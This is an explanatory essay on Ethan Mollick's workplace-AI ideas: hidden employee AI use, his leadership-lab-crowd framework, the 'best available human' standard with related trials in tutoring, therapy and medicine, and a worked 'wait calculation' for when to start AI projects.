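Harvard Business Review points out that earlier research on why employees stay silent was mostly about problems, such as bad news or ethical concerns. With AI, workers are withholding solutions instead. According to the Ukrainian site Hvylya, Mollick wrote in The Economist in 2026 that some employees "quietly work 90% less" and see no reason to mention it.

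### How common hiding is

Mollick's first evidence was a Twitter poll that he called unscientific. Over half of the generative AI users who responded said they had used it without telling anyone at least some of the time. Later surveys have larger or less self-selected samples, but they measure different things.

WalkMe, which sells software that helps employees use new tools, surveyed more than 1,000 workers in 2025. Jarroba's *“If It Works, Don’t Touch It” and Other Excuses* reports that 48.8 percent admitted hiding their AI use to avoid being judged. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries for a report published the same year, in which 57 percent of employees said they hid their use of AI and presented its work as their own. Those are two separate acts, and someone could easily do one without the other. An employee who lets a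 chatbot tidy her emails without mentioning it is hiding her AI use, but her firm loses little by not knowing.

Hiding AI use is common, but the surveys don't show how much valuable knowledge firms are losing, which is the part of Mollick's claim that matters most to them. WalkMe's survey also complicates his account of the motives. It found that 53.4 percent of executives hid their use, a higher share than among workers in general. Embarrassment explains that better than fear of a ban or of a boss who wants more output, since executives have less reason to fear either.

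Writers often confuse hidden use with the use of unapproved tools, which IT departments call shadow IT. In *Three tips to start using AI as a communications sounding board*, an article for the business school IMD, Watkins (2024) applies Mollick's term to people who use AI "without their employers' knowledge or permission". But an employee may hide her use of a chatbot that the company pays for, or use a personal account with her manager's knowledge. The widely quoted finding from Microsoft and LinkedIn's 2024 survey that 78 percent of AI users brought their own tools to work is therefore weak evidence of secrecy. A more relevant finding from the same survey, noted by the blogger Voss, is that about half were reluctant to admit using AI for their most important tasks.

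Mollick is not always careful about this either. In May 2025 he wrote that official chatbots usually reach only about 20 percent of a company's workers, while over 40 percent of workers admit to using AI at work. He took the difference partly as a sign that workers hide their AI use. But the 40 percent came from a national survey, and many of those people may work at companies with no official chatbot. Others may just prefer ChatGPT and say so openly.

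The distinction matters because the two problems need different solutions. Approving a tool lets employees use it without breaking the rules, but it doesn't help someone who is ashamed of using it. Clear rules would help somewhat with both, but many employers still lack them. Jarroba cites a 2026 poll by ISACA, an association of IT professionals, in which a quarter of organizations had no AI policy.

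Experiments suggest that the shame has a basis. In four studies published in 2025, with about 4,400 participants in all, Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll of Duke University found that people expected colleagues to think them lazier and less competent if they used AI, and that they were largely right. Participants rated an employee described as getting help from AI as lazier and less competent than one who got help from another source. The penalty shrank when AI was clearly useful for the job. In a hiring exercise, only managers who rarely used AI themselves held it against candidates, so the penalty may be smaller now that more managers use AI. If so, workers who stay silent out of habit could be overestimating the risk.

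### Leadership, lab and crowd

In 2023 Mollick proposed that firms reward workers for disclosing their AI use, with promotions, permission to work from home forever and cash prizes worth a year's salary. In the example above, the prize would be about $100,000, and the firm would make its money back within a year. He also wanted companies to guarantee that nobody would lose a job because of AI.

One Useful Thing's *Making AI Work* turned this into a formula in May 2025: leadership, lab and crowd. The crowd is the employees, who know their own jobs well enough to notice when AI helps. Leaders have to make it safe for them to speak, by saying where people may experiment and what will happen to the time saved. Leaders should also use AI openly, though the WalkMe figures suggest many do not. The lab is a small team recruited partly from the crowd's enthusiasts. It takes a good prompt and, within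 days, turns it into something the whole company can use. It also tests models on the firm's own tasks and builds tools that don't work yet, so it can try them again with each new model.

Mollick says he has seen companies offer vacations, promotions and large cash rewards, but he doesn't name them. The only companies he names are Shopify and Duolingo, and he criticizes their chief executives' widely shared memos about AI for conveying urgency without describing what work would be like. Shopify's memo required teams to show that AI couldn't do a job before they asked to hire someone, and under Duolingo's, the company would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could handle. Both also made AI use part of performance reviews, which gives employees a reason to mention it. But employees who know their company will hire fewer people if AI can do the work have good reason not to report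 that it can do theirs.

The guarantee against layoffs is the weakest part of the plan, because a company can break it. The manager who made the promise may leave, or the board may change its mind after a bad quarter, and by then the worker has already given away her method. Mollick recognizes that the plan depends on trust and says that firms with good cultures will have an advantage, but that doesn't help other firms much.

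### The organizational AI gap

On November 30, 2026, Mollick wrote that he kept hearing the same story from executives at companies that had adopted AI aggressively, including a Midwestern manufacturer, a Californian software firm, a European consultancy and an East Coast bank. In almost every company, they said, a few teams of two or three people had "quietly" become ten to a hundred times more productive than a year earlier, finishing projects that had taken dozens of people months. The companies had not become more productive to match, and the teams were causing infighting by doing work that belonged to legal, marketing or engineering.

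Mollick's explanation has changed since 2023. These teams may have started quietly, but their executives now know about them and the firms still don't benefit, so secrecy can't be the whole explanation. He now argues that AI is a "single-player" technology. One person works with one AI or directs many agents, and a company that gives 10,000 people a powerful AI has 10,000 private accounts. He and Lilach Mollick sketch four possible solutions. A company could add AI to its existing teams as a colleague or give staff a shared library of skills. More radically, it could let AI run whole processes with few people or none, or rebuild itself around a common AI system. The Google researchers tried the first of these, with mixed results.

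The productivity figures are executives' impressions, retold by Mollick, and nobody has measured the gains. He doesn't name the companies or say how they counted output, and a range from tenfold to a hundredfold is too wide to come from careful counting. Executives who have spent heavily on AI also have a reason to remember the teams it worked for. Even a real tenfold gain on one project could shrink if the count included the hours the legal department spent dealing with the result.

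## Best available human and the wait calculation: when to use AI and when to wait

Mollick tells people to try AI on everything, but after trying it they still have to decide when to rely on it. In One Useful Thing's *The Best Available Human Standard* (October 2023), he proposed a test of the same name: would the best AI you can get now handle a problem better than the best person who is able to help you? Three months later he wrote about whether to start a project with today's AI or wait for something better.

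### Better than whom?

People often compare AI with the greatest experts. In *Stop Complaining AI Isn't Perfect*, the business professor McNeilly recalls a panelist who dismissed worries about AI-written student papers because AI would never write like Shakespeare, although students don't write like Shakespeare either.

In *Compare AI to Average Humans, Not the Best Human*, the usability expert Nielsen proposes a lower bar, which an AI passes if it scores higher than the average of the people who normally do the task. He cites insurance data in which self-driving cars led to 0.08 injury claims per million miles, against 1.09 for human drivers. An average makes sense for driving because everyone else on the road shares the risk and can't choose who is driving.

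Mollick's test is for one person with one problem, and a comparison with the average human is much less useful to that person. An AI that beats the average math tutor is still the wrong choice for a child whose aunt teaches math brilliantly, while even a worse AI may suit a child who has no tutor.

Suppose a tenant comes home on a Friday evening to a letter telling her to move out, and wants to know if it is valid. If her sister is a housing lawyer, she should call her sister. If the best person she can reach is a neighbor who once fought an eviction, a good chatbot can probably explain the rules better than he can. If she has three weeks to reply, a free legal clinic that opens on Monday would be better still, and she could use the chatbot to prepare her questions. If she has to reply by nine on Monday morning, the clinic can't help her. The chatbot is equally good in all of these cases,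 so her choice depends on who else can help her and how soon.

Price matters too. McNeilly's neighbors were arguing about how to split the cost of repaving their road, and a lawyer's advice would have cost him about as much as the paving, so he asked an AI.

### The co-founder and the coach

Mollick began with two uses that he felt qualified to judge. According to a study he cited, about a third of Americans had thought of a start-up idea in the previous five years, but few had acted on it. An experienced co-founder would help, but they are hard to find. In a 20-minute session, Mollick had GPT-4 suggest ten businesses for an MBA student, write a pitch for one of them and build a mock-up of its website. He then told it to play a high school teacher and criticize the product, and found its objections useful.

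Mollick said a good human co-founder would be better than an AI one. But in his own research, solo founders had done no worse than teams, so an AI co-founder is useful only if founders do better with it than alone, and a quick mock-up doesn't show that they do.

His coaching example, the after-action review, is stronger because the alternative is often no review, and leading one takes more patience than expertise. In these reviews, a team discusses what it was trying to do, what happened and why. Mollick cited a meta-analysis in which regular debriefs improved team performance by up to 25 percent, but many teams hold them rarely or only after a failure. His prompt told GPT-4 to run the meeting, ask for more when an answer was short, and finish with a table of lessons.

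Mollick admitted he had only "hints and intuitions" that AI met his standard in either case. He thought people could safely experiment because they would still make the decisions.

He was more worried about education, health care and mental health, and wrote that the AI of the time couldn't do any of them "well or safely, yet". The standard matters most in these areas because for many people "the Best Available Human is nobody". He urged professionals to find out quickly where the tools worked and where they failed, because people were already using them and might not listen to expert advice if it came too late.

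### What the trials compared

Researchers have since run many trials in these areas, but few test Mollick's question directly. The answer depends on what the comparison group received.

*Tutoring.* *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial with 165 students in UK secondary schools. When a student started a session on the math platform Eedi, the platform randomly assigned either a human tutor or LearnLM, Google's AI model for teaching. A human tutor reviewed every message LearnLM drafted before the student saw it. Students who had worked with LearnLM were 5.5 percentage points more likely to solve a new kind of problem correctly than students who had a human tutor alone. The trial therefore compared a tutor with a tutor plus AI, and neither is available to a child who has no tutor.

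*AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) also compared AI with professionals while keeping a professional involved. Its 263 participants were taking an online course of cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. They received feedback from either a human or an AI, and psychologists reviewed what the AI wrote. The researchers misled some participants about which they were getting, to separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of believing that a person wrote it.

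*The Digital Mirror*, a review of AI in mental health, describes the best-known trial comparing a therapy chatbot with no help, by Michael Heinz and colleagues. Among its 210 participants, those who used the chatbot for a month improved more than those on a waiting list. But staff monitored the conversations and could step in, and a person talking to a chatbot alone at night has no such supervision.

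*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combined ten studies of depression, with 1,301 participants, and found that chatbots reduced symptoms by 0.4 standard deviations compared with control groups. This means the average chatbot user was less depressed than about 65 percent of the control group. The results varied a lot between studies, and eight studies of anxiety showed practically no effect. A person with nobody to talk to might therefore reasonably try a CBT chatbot for depression but expect little from it for anxiety.

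Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) came closer to addressing Mollick's question in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. They randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or assessments alone. Many people without a therapist will turn to ordinary ChatGPT, so it belongs in the comparison. This pilot study was too small to settle the matter, but larger trials should copy its design.

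In medicine, most of the evidence compares AI with doctors. DHInsights reports on a study that gave a language model the real records of emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model did well against physicians both when patients arrived and at the end of their emergency visit. The study tested diagnosis from records, so it can't show whether patients would have recovered sooner. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a plain chatbot with AI agents that help patients prepare for an appointment. It can show which AI is better, but not whether either is better than a nurse or than patients preparing on their own.

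Mollick's 2023 warning about medicine now looks dated. According to Medical Economics, an essay in the journal JAMA in August 2026 argued that AI working alone could soon give better care than physicians, even those who use AI. Mollick's own view has also changed a lot, and in November 2026 he called the best model "almost" AGI. If he is right, AI will usually beat the best available human at intellectual work on a computer, and the harder cases will be those that need a physical examination or a personal relationship.

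### Objections to the standard

The standard requires someone to judge how good the AI is. A reader of One Useful Thing asked how he could know whether an AI's plausible summary of his survey data was true without spending hours analyzing the data himself. This judgment is hardest where the standard favors AI, because people who know less than the AI are less able to catch its mistakes.

Mollick's answer, which he gave to managers at a 2024 event, is that people should check the output anyway (Eastwood, *How to tap AI's potential while avoiding its pitfalls in the workplace*, MIT Sloan). Checking may not be enough. Physicians Practice (2026), describing the JAMA essay, cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which pairing a person with AI helped only when the person was already better than the AI, and human review made the results worse when the AI was better. *Will AI alone best physician-AI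 collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026) reports that doctors are sometimes poor judges of when to trust a model.

A better reply is that users shouldn't have to judge the AI themselves. Patients don't test their own medicines, because somebody else has already run the trials. Mollick was asking professionals for something similar in 2023. Such testing works for algebra, where an answer is right or wrong, but less well for personal problems. Another reader said that when he asked Claude for help with his relationship, it usually told him to leave his partner.

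Bad advice can also be worse than none. When nobody is available, the alternative to using AI is doing nothing, which is often fairly safe. Suppose an AI's advice is right 95 times in 100. Following it is better than doing nothing only if the average wrong answer does less than 19 times as much harm as the average right answer does good. Advice on a cover letter easily meets that condition. Advice on a dose of heart medicine for a small child may not, even if the AI is right more often than any relative would be.

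The third worry is that Mollick's standard takes the available people as given, when budgets partly determine who is available. A school district could decide never to hire a human tutor because an AI tutor is better than none. The sociologist Allison Pugh, whom Commonweal interviewed about her book *The Last Human Job*, wants society to resist automating work that depends on empathy and mutual recognition, in fields such as medicine and teaching. Nielsen would reply that the world has far more villages than top experts, so refusing AI wouldn't bring an expert to most of them.

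I think each is right about a different decision. A parent choosing tonight can't change the school's staff, but the school board can. The board should compare AI with the tutor it could hire for the same money, or with a tutor who uses AI, which is roughly what the UK trial tested.

Klein (2026), in *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen*, offers some evidence that AI needn't displace people. Mollick had told him about the test, and over the past year Klein found that AI was often better than his best available person, because his editor has to sleep and he sees his therapist once a week at most. Yet he ended up wanting more from the people around him. When an AI described his symptoms as concerning, he went to his doctor, who diagnosed allergies, but someone without a doctor would have been left with the AI's alarming answer.

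The standard in Klein's column and MIT Sloan's article came directly from Mollick. Nielsen makes a similar argument under his own name. McNeilly recommends a "Best Available Human Option" and credits the name to an audience member, who had called it "the Best Average Available Human". The idea is therefore circulating, but few people seem to use Mollick's phrase unless they heard it from him. McNeilly also sets limits that Mollick's wording lacks, saying that air safety, nuclear power and criminal sentencing need layers of checks, no matter how the AI compares with one person.

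### From Barnard's Star to GPT-4

The wait calculation comes from the study of interstellar travel. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, asked when a crew should leave for Barnard's Star, six light-years away, if ships keep getting faster. A later ship will overtake a crew that leaves too early, while a crew that leaves too late loses more time waiting than it gains in speed. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes his answer, which was to leave in about 635 years and arrive 145 years later.

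The problem is older than the term "wait calculation". Centauri Dreams, a blog about interstellar flight, cites a 1944 story by A. E. van Vogt in which faster ships overtake travelers who left earlier. In 1999 Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, worked out the same mathematics for computers whose power doubled every 18 months. They found that any calculation that would take less than 26 months should start at once. For one that would take 41 months, a researcher could take a year off, buy a faster machine and still finish about three months sooner.

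Mollick applied the idea to AI in January 2024, in the One Useful Thing post *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation*. The post opens with a trip to Barnard's Star, which would take 12,000 years with today's rockets but less than 50 with a fusion engine that is possible in theory. Nobody wants to leave now if later fusion ships will overtake their descendants.

Mollick thought he had made that mistake with two projects, and wrote of both, "We could have waited". With the board game designer Justin Gary, he had built a game that led teams through the steps of innovation, and groups often produced a dozen or more good ideas in an hour. They were discussing an improved version when GPT-4 proved better at generating ideas than most people. Mollick wrote a prompt that produced a few dozen ideas in a couple of minutes. He had also spent nearly a decade helping build Wharton Interactive, which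 makes business simulations and software tools for creating them. Prompts could now do much of what the custom software did.

He added that this was an oversimplification, because he couldn't have written the prompts without what he had learned from building the games.

### A simple wait calculation

Mollick said that readers didn't need formal math. The math here is only an illustration, but it shows that waiting is worthwhile less often than the Barnard's Star story suggests.

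Suppose a project would take T0 months with today's AI, and that the time needed shrinks at a steady rate r as AI improves. If you wait t months, the work itself takes T0·e^(−rt) months, so you finish after

t + T0·e^(−rt)

months. A little more waiting is worthwhile as long as it shortens the work by more than the time you wait. The two are equal when r·T0·e^(−rt) = 1, so the best delay is

t = ln(r·T0)/r

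if r·T0 is greater than 1. Otherwise you should start now.

If the time needed halves every six months, r is about 0.116. For a 12-month project the best delay is then about 2.8 months, and you finish after 11.5 months. Waiting has saved you half a month. Any job that would take less than about 8.7 months should start immediately. (With speeds that double every century and a 12,000-year trip, the formula gives a wait of 638 years and a journey of 144, very close to Kennedy's result.)

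The case for waiting is weaker still if AI can speed up only part of the work. Suppose half of that 12-month project consists of interviews that AI can't shorten. Only the other six months of work can shrink, which is below the 8.7-month threshold, so starting now would finish the project sooner than waiting.

### Switching models along the way

I think the best objection to the analogy came from a reader of One Useful Thing. Unlike a ship, which can't fit a new engine after it has left, a project can adopt a new model when it comes out and keep its data, its tests and what the team has learned.

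The same illustration can include this. If the team always uses the latest AI, its speed grows as it works, and it finishes after ln(1 + r·T0)/r months. With the same six-month halving time, the results are:

| Time needed with today's AI | Best delay if you can't switch | Total time with that delay | Total time if you start now and switch freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | none | 6 months | 4.6 months |
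| 12 months | 2.8 months | 11.5 months | 7.5 months |
| 24 months | 8.8 months | 17.5 months | 11.5 months |

If switching loses no time, waiting never makes a project finish sooner. Real projects fall somewhere between the last two columns. Mollick's software tools were close to the launched ship, because a new model replaced them instead of speeding up the work on them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar point when, by Mollick's account, he told entrepreneurs not to build around GPT-4's limitations because GPT-5 would fix most of them. But GPT-5 didn't come out until August 2025, so a founder who had stopped work to wait for it would have lost 19 months.

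One of Mollick's readers, who was writing a novel, avoided having to choose between starting and waiting. He worked first on the plot and the characters, which AI was worst at, and put off drafting the scenes until a better model could help. Reordering the work in this way loses much less time than delaying all of it.

### Why waiting is a "lazy tyranny"

Mollick doesn't explain his title, but the essay makes its meaning fairly clear. Waiting is lazy because you do nothing while others improve the technology. It can become a tyranny because the same reasoning applies every year, so a person who always follows it may never start.

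Mollick names two traps. In the learning trap, people who wait never gain the experience they would need to use better AI well. In the incentive trap, they put everything off in the hope that AI will do it someday, and miss the enjoyment of doing it themselves. Kennedy had used "incentive trap" to describe a civilization that keeps postponing its voyages because each crew fears a later one will overtake it. He thought this was irrational, since there is a best time to leave.

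Mollick also asks what happens if the forecast is wrong. The calculation depends on a growth rate that nobody knows for AI. *Simulations* (2012), which applies the same formula to scientific computing, warns that Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. Mollick advised against taking wait calculations "too seriously" and said he wouldn't let one stop him from doing anything he wanted to do.

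In spaceflight, Kennedy returned to the wait calculation in a 2013 paper, and *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017) extended the problem to probes that travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. For AI, the clearest uses of the term outside Mollick's essay are by his own readers. One had done a wait calculation for surgery on his elbow and knee, and another replied that knees also get worse while you wait. There is little evidence that the term has spread further in discussions of AI.

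Mollick now puts more weight on using existing AI. Mollick (2026) wrote in *The Overhang* in September that people who focus only on future AI overlook how capable today's models are, and that with proper guidance these models can reliably do weeks' worth of human work. This also changes the wait calculation, because a job that once took a year and now takes three weeks is far too short to be worth delaying, even if AI improves twice as fast as in the illustration.
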